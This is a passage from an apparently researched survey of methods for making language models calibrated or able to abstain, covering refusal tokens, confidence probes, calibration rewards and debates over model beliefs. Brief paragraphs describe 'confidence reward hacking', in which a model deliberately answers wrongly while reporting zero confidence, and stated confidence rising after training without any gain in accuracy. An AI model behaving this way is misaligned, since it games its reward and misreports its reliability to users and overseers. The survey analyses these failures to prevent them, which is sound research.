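| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA the gain came with no loss of recall. On PopQA the model attempted only about 26% of the sentences. Its errors fell from 64.5% of all sentences to about 6%, but it also lost more than two fifths of its correct completions. A baseline that needs no training came close on most of these sets. It samples several answers and abstains unless more than half of them agree in meaning. On TriviaQA its precision was 68.5% and its recall was 52.5%. The token's main advantage over this baseline is that it needs only one run of the model.

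Training pushes the model hardest towards [IDK] after confident mistakes, and more gently when the model had spread its probability widely, so λ does not quite measure uncertainty. If a model gives 0.06 to its top-ranked day for a birthday and 0.04 to the correct one, λ is only 0.17. If it gives 0.9 to a wrong day and 0.01 to the correct one, λ is 0.49.

The objective also counts a prediction as wrong whenever the text continued differently. Training therefore pushes a model towards [IDK] when it prefers "biggest" where the writer chose "largest", even though it isn't missing any fact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may not suit every token and suggest restricting it to tokens such as names. When they tested the model on writing summaries, they ignored [IDK] because a long text gives the model many chances to produce it.

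The training can also fail. Without the cap on λ and the extra loss, models learned to put most of their probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training went badly wrong in the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters.

A later paper, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), moved the token to the end of the answer. It argues that a refusal token in the middle of generation forces a decision at each token, which creates a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. The method samples five answers to each training question and has another model judge them. If all five are wrong, the training example is the correct answer followed by the "I don't know" token. Adding the token after the answer worked better than replacing the answer with it.

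In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, 92.1% of the answers with the token were wrong on HaluEval, a general question set, compared with about 70% of all answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the figures were 78.3% and about 37%. The model also put the token on 11.4% of its right answers on HaluEval and 3.7% on SciQ. The token therefore contains information about errors. But the method makes it a better report by producing it too late to change the answer, so it no longer works as a confidence channel.

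Current models can also trade coverage for accuracy without a special token. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose an answer. With the option, it abstained on 96.4% of questions, and 98.4% of its remaining responses were correct. If it could answer some questions and guessed the rest among four choices, a score of 53.8% would mean it could answer about 38%, far more than the 3.6% it attempted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash abstained on 84.6% of questions, but only 69.9% of its remaining responses were correct.

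Rewards can also teach a model to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.3% to 41.0%. Only 10.3% of its responses were then wrong, leaving 48.7% right, compared with a baseline accuracy of 67.5%. Such training can affect more than the final response. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training a model to abstain on under-specified problems raised its average token entropy on one set of such problems from 0.28 to 0.45. The model became less likely to invent a missing premise and continue confidently from it.

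### Feeding the discarded distribution back in

In ordinary generation, the model's next input is the embedding of the sampled token, which is the same whether that token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.30. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, proposed a method called Mixture of Inputs that leaves the printed text alone but changes this input. The program prints the sampled token as usual, then gives the model a weighted average of all the token embeddings *e*ᵢ:

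next input = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

The weights come from a Bayesian calculation. Before the draw, each token *i* starts with a "count" of *Hp*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is its probability and *H* is the entropy divided by its largest possible value for a vocabulary of *V* tokens:

*H* = −(1/ln *V*) Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The draw then adds β + 1 − *H* to the count of the sampled token, where β is a setting that the user chooses. The counts add up to β + 1, so each token's share is

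*w*ᵢ = [*Hp*ᵢ + (β + 1 − *H*)*y*ᵢ] / (β + 1)

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. This is the average of the posterior, under a Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over sets of proportions).

Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, β is 1, and the program draws "April":

| Token | Probability | Weight, three-token vocabulary | Weight, 128,000-token vocabulary |
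|---|---|---|---|
| "March" | 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.022 |
| "April" (sampled) | 0.3 | 0.672 | 0.969 |
| "May" | 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.009 |

In the three-token vocabulary, *H* is 0.94, and a third of the next input comes from months the program did not draw. The last column keeps the same probabilities but uses a vocabulary of realistic size. *H* falls to 0.09, because three candidates are a tiny part of the possible spread, and the input is 97% "April". In practice, the method gives the model little information about the alternatives.

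Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on four open reasoning models, with no further training. The table shows average accuracy over competition mathematics, number puzzles, graduate-level science questions and programming:

| Model | Sampled token only (%) | Distribution only (%) | Mixture of Inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 72.9 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 53.1 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
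| Gemma 3 27B | 40.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B | 58.3 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

The average gain over ordinary generation was 1.8 points, with improvements in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task. Some of this gain may come from tuning. On the mathematics and number puzzles, Zhuang and colleagues reported the best setting for each method, and their method had six values of β to try in addition to the settings it shared with ordinary generation. On the other two tasks, where they fixed the settings in advance, the gain averaged 1.3 points.

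Feeding in the distribution without the sampled token hurt three of the four models, by 6 to 12 points. Zhuang and colleagues also tried feeding hidden states back in, and found that the models could not use them without retraining. An existing network can therefore use a new channel only if the channel's contents resemble the inputs the network learned to process. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) generalizes the approach by drawing several tokens at each step and combining their embeddings. The model uses these mixtures while it reasons and single tokens for the answer.

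This is a working channel, since the blended input reaches every layer at the next position. However, it carries the next-token distribution, so uncertainty about wording ("biggest" or "largest") affects it in the same way as uncertainty about a fact ("March" or "April"). The tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the models became better at recognizing their own mistakes.

### Weighting attention by uncertainty

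Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, put uncertainty inside the attention calculation. Their method uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero. Engineers normally use it only in training, but UAT-LITE keeps it on and runs the same input several times, usually ten. For each token, it measures how much each coordinate of the embedding varies between runs and averages these standard deviations to get *U*. It then shrinks the attention scores:

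new score = old score × exp(−γ*U*)

With γ = 0.5 and *U* = 0.3, the factor is 0.86. If a token's scores for two other tokens are 4 and 1, they become 3.44 and 0.86, and the higher-scoring token's share of attention falls from 0.95 to 0.93. In the default version, *U* belongs to the token receiving information, so an uncertain token spreads its attention more evenly. Another version, in which *U* belongs to the token supplying the information, improved calibration further on two datasets but sharply reduced accuracy on a third.

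Hossain and colleagues built the method for BERT-type classifiers, which read a whole text and choose a label, and left models that generate text to future work. Averaged over three classification tasks, the results were:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.107 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.096 |
| Dropout with ordinary attention, three versions | 0.089 to 0.116 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.038 |

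Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number fitted to labelled examples and takes almost no extra time. UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as ordinary BERT. It also did slightly worse than the best version of plain dropout, so the table offers little evidence that sending the uncertainty through attention improved calibration.

The choice of the embedding layer may explain why. The network has not yet combined the words there, so "Sydney" has the same embedding in a true sentence as at the same position in a false one. With standard dropout at the 10% rate used there, the standard deviation of a coordinate is exactly a third of its absolute size. *U* should therefore reflect only the size of the token's coordinates and the noise from using just ten runs. Hossain and colleagues did find a moderate rank correlation, about 0.37, between *U* and the entropy of the final prediction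 on one dataset, but a weaker one on another. Measuring the variation in later layers would bring in the context but take more computation.

### Delaying the choice of token

Some models predict a vector instead of a probability for each token. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called CALM, mainly to reduce the computation needed to generate text. It compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which a decoder can recover over 99.9% of the tokens. A transformer then predicts one vector at a time. But CALM decodes each vector immediately and gives the resulting tokens to the transformer as its next input, because performance dropped when Shao and colleagues fed the vectors back. Any uncertainty in the vector is therefore lost at every step, as in an ordinary model.

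Naparstek (2026), in *Token Maturation*, which a later version renames *Projected Autoregression*, waits before choosing. The model keeps a tail of up to 16 unfinished vectors after the text it has already written. On each pass, it moves every unfinished vector *z* part of the way towards its latest prediction *ẑ*:

new *z* = *z* + rate × (*ẑ* − *z*)

The vector at the front of the tail then becomes the nearest token in the vocabulary, and a new random vector joins at the back. Before a vector becomes a token, it can lie between several tokens, and the model can still revise it based on its neighbours. Naparstek found that vectors in the tail moved towards the centre of a shrinking group of plausible tokens. The alternatives are lost only when an ordinary token embedding replaces the front vector.

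A model of this kind has no softmax over the vocabulary to give each token a probability. CALM's output network turns a hidden state and some random noise into one possible vector, so a user can draw samples but can't look up how likely each one was. Shao and colleagues evaluate the model from pairs of samples. For samples *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the actual text *y*, the score is

[1 if *x*₁ = *y*] + [1 if *x*₂ = *y*] − [1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂]

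On average this equals 2P(*y*) − Σ P(*x*)², a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. Suppose the next word is "Canberra" 65% of the time and "Sydney" 35% of the time. A model that draws the words in those proportions scores 0.545 on average, while one that always draws "Canberra" scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Without the last term, the overconfident model would score higher. The score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best average.

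This score evaluates a model over many texts whose continuation is already known. To estimate confidence in a single new answer, a user would have to sample repeatedly and count. With 100 samples, an estimate near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05. Distances between vectors take less compute, but they are not probabilities. Naparstek converted the similarity between an unfinished vector and each token into a distribution. The distribution's entropy stayed at about 3.9 nats almost until the model chose a token. That is equivalent to an even choice among roughly 50 tokens, yet the text was coherent. The figure also depends on the temperature used in the conversion.

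Waiting doesn't make the text true either. Given the prompt "In the summer of 1969, humanity achieved something remarkable when", Naparstek's model continued with the discovery of two types of life on Earth.

Naparstek's model has something close to a dedicated confidence signal. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 for how settled its vector is, and the network receives that number along with the vector. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) use a similar idea in a diffusion model, which turns noise into a whole passage over several steps. Their model tracks each token's progress separately, so tokens predicted with more confidence can settle sooner. In both designs, the number describes progress towards a choice of token. In Naparstek's model, a fixed schedule sets that number regardless of what the text claims.

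### One reserved coordinate for credence

The simplest proposal would reserve one coordinate of the residual stream for a number *c*, the model's credence in the current statement. Every later layer could read it, and attention could carry it to later positions. The following version is an illustration and does not describe a published system. Developers would add a term to the usual training loss for each statement with a known truth value *t*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

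total loss = next-token loss + μ × [−*t* ln *c* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *c*)]

The constant μ sets how much the new term matters.

Ordinary text does not come with values of *t*. Azaria and Mitchell had a few thousand labelled statements, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a billion tokens just to adapt an existing model. Software can produce labels in bulk, but they measure something else. Labels for whether the model predicted the next token would train *c* to represent predictability. Labels for whether sampled answers match a known answer would train it to represent answer confidence, and only for questions that someone has already answered. Scientist AI doesn't need token labels because it gives probabilities to whole sentences, but those probabilities must still acquire the right meaning.

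Even with perfect labels, a statement takes many tokens, and *c* has a value at each of them. Suppose a model is about to complete "The capital of Australia is". It gives "Canberra" 0.65, "Sydney" 0.30 and everything else 0.05, and its credences in the finished statements would be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.02. Before the draw, the chance that the finished statement will be true is

0.65 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.64

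If the program samples "Sydney", *c* should drop to 0.02. The same coordinate would therefore have to hold a forecast about the model's own answer at one token and its confidence in a specific claim at the next.

*c* can also go out of date, because later words can change a claim. In "The bridge opened in 1932, according to a plaque that turned out to be forged", the model computes *c* at "1932" before it has processed "forged". In a standard transformer, later tokens can't alter earlier hidden states, so the old value remains available to attention. Naparstek's tail would allow some revision, but only for the last 16 positions. A single number also can't express that "Canberra, the largest city in Australia, is its capital" is wrong about the size and right about the capital. Developers could train *c* only at the ends of statements, but they would then need a way to identify where each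 statement ends and which one *c* refers to.

The network might also not use the coordinate. The added loss trains it to write a good value of *c*, but does not train later layers to read that value. If they never do, the design is just a confidence head inside the network. Thousands of other coordinates remain free, and a signal stored among them may be more useful than *c* for predicting text. Training can easily leave capacity unused, as it did in one version of CALM, where 71 of the 128 coordinates in the compressed vector became pure noise. Shao and colleagues fixed this by removing the benefit of letting a coordinate carry less than a minimum amount of information. A similar rule could keep *c* from becoming empty, but it would not determine what information *c* contains.

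If the network does use *c*, later training may distort it. Suppose a model abstains whenever *c* is below 0.5, and developers then reward it with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On a question it would answer correctly 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Training would therefore push *c* above 0.5, although the chance of a right answer is still 0.3. Deducting a point for wrong answers removes this incentive, since answering then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. But the model would abstain whether *c* was 0.49 or 0.01 and earn the same reward, so the reward would not preserve the difference between those levels of confidence.

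The added loss preserves that difference because it is lowest when *c* matches how often the statements are true. Developers could keep using this loss during later training and prevent the reward from adjusting *c* directly. The reward would still change the hidden states from which the network computes *c*, so developers would need to check *c* against fresh labelled statements after each round of training.

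## The view that calibrated outputs are enough

A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs a number that matches how often such answers are right. On this view, developers can train a model to output that number without finding out how the network computes it. They could apply the loss proposed for a reserved credence coordinate directly to the percentage the model writes. Users can read that percentage through any interface, and anyone with a set of graded answers can test its calibration.

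### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

The first widely used scores of this kind needed no extra training of the model. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

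semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) log₂ P(meaning)

Suppose ten runs produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. The entropy is 1.85 bits over the four strings but 0.88 bits over the two meanings, because grouping the answers by meaning removes the uncertainty that comes only from wording. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would have been zero.

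Low semantic entropy shows that a model's answers agree in meaning, but they can all be wrong. A model that gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. The score isn't a probability of being right, and computing it requires running the model many times for each question.

### Why pretraining can calibrate meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) use the same groups to define semantic confidence as the total probability of the most likely meaning. In the example, this is 0.7 for Canberra. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, the most likely meaning is right 70% of the time.

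Pretraining scores tokens and never mentions meanings, so it isn't obvious that a model should be calibrated in this sense. The explanation starts with a model that is not. Suppose that on questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, the top meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer with that meaning by 6/7, and of every other answer by 4/3, would lower its confidence to 0.6. The training loss would rise by ln(7/6) = 0.154 when the top meaning is right and fall by ln(4/3) = 0.288 when it is wrong. On average it would change by

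0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

A miscalibrated model could therefore have predicted the text better with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the network can compute before it starts to answer. To make every Canberra answer slightly less likely, the network has to change the probability of the first token, which might be "It's" or "The", and this requires an estimate of how likely it is to give Canberra as the answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The estimate would be an internal quantity, so this explanation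 of calibrated outputs partly agrees with the view that hidden states already contain confidence. However, the estimate is about which answer the model will give, and computing it doesn't require information about which answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question in two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

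Chain-of-thought reasoning broke the calibration on mathematics. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't tell what its answer will be until it has worked through the problem. Base models became underconfident. For example, if the right answer appears in 60% of the runs on nearly every question, the most common answer is almost always right, but the semantic confidence is only 0.6.

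Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning in general in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, but their comparison of three related Mistral 7B models suggests that the cause is the training objective. The base model and the model trained to imitate good responses were both fairly well calibrated. The third model, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was much worse calibrated. The argument still applies to imitation training, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but not to preference training, which uses a different one.

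They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on that read only a school mathematics question and predicted the distribution of the model's answers. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so it could indicate in advance where a model's semantic confidence is likely to be reliable.

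The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, because it consists of common misconceptions.

This supports the view less than it might seem to, because most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning and often reason before they answer, and calibration fails under those conditions. Even where calibration holds, a user would have to sample many answers to estimate the confidence in one.

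### Scores from a single response

Cheaper scores use the token probabilities of a response that the model has already generated. In mathematics, the final answer is a bad place to look for them. A model that has wrongly worked out a total as 48 will copy "48" into its answer with a probability near 1. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the average probability of the answer tokens with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. They tested five open models on three sets of mathematics problems, and the whole-response average had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on an ordinary set and a harder one were:

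| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |

Ma and colleagues found that small differences between right and wrong solutions build up over the reasoning. But the low ECE on GSM8K may be largely a coincidence. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it is between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K. If the score is overconfident throughout GSMHard, its mean there is about 0.81. Mean confidence would then have barely changed while accuracy fell by 47 points, and the score would look calibrated only where accuracy is near 80%.

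Rescaling with labelled examples corrects much of this. Rescaling with as few as 50 graded answers substantially reduced the ECE of this model's answer-token score. But the correction doesn't always transfer between datasets. Applying one learned on GSMHard to GSM8K increased the ECE by about 0.2.

Token probabilities can also give a score for a statement that someone else has written. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely a model finds the same claim after a prompt describing true statements and after one describing false statements. The difference is the contrastive factual evidence:

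*E* = log p(claim | true-statement prompt) − log p(claim | false-statement prompt)

They divide each log-probability by the number of tokens and average *E* over five pairs of prompts. A rare name makes a claim less likely after both prompts, so its effect largely cancels. Bayes' rule then suggests a probability of truth:

p(true) = σ(*E* + ln[share of true claims / share of false claims])

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −2.0 after the true-statement prompt and −2.4 after the other, so *E* is 0.4. If half of all claims are true, p(true) is 0.60. If only a tenth are true, it falls to 0.14.

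Srey and colleagues tested 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 48,680 statements in eight languages, assuming equal numbers of true and false claims. Their method's probability estimates had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods compared, at 0.115. Their AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate true claims from false ones, was 0.689. A normalized version of P(True), the probability that a model labels a claim true, had a slightly better AUROC of 0.694 but an ECE of 0.206.

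The average ECE makes the method look better than it is. A score based on the plain probability of the sentence had a lower ECE in six of the eight languages, although it was little better than guessing at separating true from false claims. The new method had the lower average because of Hindi and Thai, where its AUROC was only about 0.6 and its Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get. In English, it did separate true from false claims, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.552 for the plain sentence probability. Its calibration also depends on knowing the share of true claims. When Srey and colleagues made one class much more common but kept assuming an even split, the ECE rose to as much as 0.4.

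### Rewarding an accurate percentage

The most direct way to get a trustworthy number is to reward a model for stating one. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and change the reward to

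reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 at *q* = 0.7 and 0.30 at *q* = 1, which represents certainty.

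The penalty alone would create a bad incentive, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has no penalty. Adding *c* removes this incentive. At the best *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, while one with a 0.2 chance has an expected reward of 0.04.

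Some penalties that favour honest percentages lack this property. Doubling the squared term changes the expected reward to 2*p*² − *p*, which is −0.12 for an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right. The model would get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They found that it can arise selectively on practical datasets when the reward permits it, and derived conditions that rule it out.

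Their analysis also shows how this reward relates to abstention. Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that pays one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A single quiz doesn't reward a model for distinguishing confidence levels on the same side of *t*. But imagine that stating *q* means entering every quiz with a threshold below *q*, and give the quiz at threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*). The total payments are

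right answer: ∫₀^*q* 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^*q* 2*t* d*t* = −*q*²

Damani and colleagues' reward has these two values, and it preserves the differences between levels of confidence because it tests the model at every threshold. Other weights penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, or the reverse, and Tan and colleagues found that the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

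Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had something to be unsure about. They then also tested the models on six other question sets:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
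| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than a point and gave the best calibration. On the six other sets, however, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

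The comparison with the classifier may depend on how long it trains. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such estimators overfit. With more training, one estimator's Brier score on new kinds of questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. After they limited the training, their estimator's AUROC was higher than that of confidence trained with RLCR's reward, by 0.161 on the training task and 0.078 on others.

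Xu and colleagues conclude that models' internal representations contain richer confidence signals than the models put into words. Their estimator, though, is a complete second language model, trained to grade the question and response as text. The result shows that a specialized grader can do better than the answering model's stated confidence, but not that the answering model's hidden states contained the additional information. A second model is acceptable for someone who wants only a reliable number, although it takes more computation.

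### Writing a probe's score into the answer

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions would be right. The probe reads the model's hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

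They then used the probe to make training examples. The model answered each training question 20 times, and the probe scored each response. A program replaced the confidence stated in the reasoning and after the answer with the probe's score. For example, the model had named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the response 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. Another language model rejected examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses.

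The resulting model states its confidence in text and needs no probe. The table compares it with models that learned from other signals, on new trivia questions and on three other factual sets:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
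| *ConfTuner*, which applies a Brier-type loss to the stated number | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses without changing the numbers left the expected calibration error on the other sets at 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all the improvement.

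The comparison with the share of right answers is surprising because that share was a more accurate estimate of how well the model did on each training question. Xi and colleagues think the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on the model's hidden state. The share of right answers also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't encode, and a model can only memorize that variation question by question. As evidence, they combined the probe's ranking of the training examples with the values of the other labels, which lowered the ECE on the other sets from 0.227 to 0.145, most of the way to 0.113.

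The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer, and is much weaker at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question. It also misses confident misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was 0.67. A model trained on those scores has the same weakness.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trains a probe to predict correctness from a model's hidden states after the model has answered, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's scores from the hidden states before the answer. On factual questions, averaged over five open models, an ordinary probe on the earlier states had an AUROC of 0.696, the second predictor reached 0.731, and the probe on the later states reached 0.756. In mathematics, the second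 predictor's gain over the ordinary probe was smaller, from 0.634 to 0.652. The method estimates confidence without generating an answer, but it doesn't put that confidence into words, so using it requires access to the hidden states.

Training a model to state its confidence can also fail because of the choice of examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all these examples had a target of 95%, and the model learned to say 95% almost every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy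 fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and the answers it gave those ratings were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, which corresponds to an ECE of about 0.18. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups without learning accurate percentages. A linear probe on the original model's final layer had already reached an AUROC of 0.805.

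### When the teacher is an internal readout

One objection is that some of these successes depend on the internal quantity that proponents tell developers to ignore. Xi and colleagues had to find a confidence signal in the hidden states before they could train the model to state it. The probe they used also mattered to the result, because training on its estimates worked better than training on the model's measured success rate.

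A defender of the view can reply that only developers, who have access to the hidden states, need the probe, and only during training. The probe is also optional. RLCR and *ConfTuner* use only an answer key, and *ConfTuner* came close to the probe-trained model on ECE and ranked answers better on the unfamiliar question sets. But *ConfTuner* trains only the final number. When the model also stated a confidence in its reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-based method.

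The reply succeeds as a point about engineering, since training on outputs avoids the need to locate the information behind a model's stated confidence. But it doesn't show that the internal quantity is absent or irrelevant, because the network must still compute that information in its hidden states to state an accurate percentage.

Developers who discard the readout also lose a possible check on the model's stated confidence. Suppose later training rewards a model for sounding helpful, and its stated confidence rises from 70% to 90% while its accuracy stays the same. Developers can detect the change by grading new answers where answer keys exist. On questions that nobody can grade, a sudden gap between the probe's score and the stated percentage could be a useful warning. The gap would not show which number to trust, since the developers fitted the probe on questions with known answers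 and the later training may have changed the hidden states it reads.

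## The view that no such quantity exists to be found

If hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe trained on them can usually fit any true/false labelling of 1,000 statements, even a random one. Testing the probe on new statements catches that failure, but a probe that passes may still be detecting one of the many other properties of a sentence that correlate with its truth. Sceptics conclude that nobody has yet identified a quantity that deserves to be called a language model's belief, and that there may be none. Even Keeling and Street, who find it plausible that models have credences, think that scientists' claims about those credences may be generally false because the experimental methods don't track the truth.

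### Whether a text predictor could have beliefs

Some critics deny that language models could have beliefs even in principle. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model captures only which words tend to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

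Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), two philosophers who are themselves sceptical of probes, reject this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* because it infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Tracking the truth might be a good way to predict words, even if the training never rewards truth directly. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this with evolution, which favours reproduction but still produced people who track the truth in at least some domains.

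Shanahan also holds that nothing counts as a belief unless its holder can update it in response to evidence. The 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* replies that models can update in two ways. Training changes their weights, and a model with fixed weights can still adjust to information in its prompt, though only temporarily. If this is right, experiments have to settle whether models have beliefs.

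### The negation tests

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. They trained the same kind of classifier on statements about six topics, tested it on a seventh, and kept the most accurate of ten classifiers for each layer. They then tested the classifiers on negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a further test, they added the affirmative statements about the test topic to the training data, along with negated statements about another topic. The accuracies were:

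| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Science, negated | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Science, negated, with the added training data | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated, with the added training data | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

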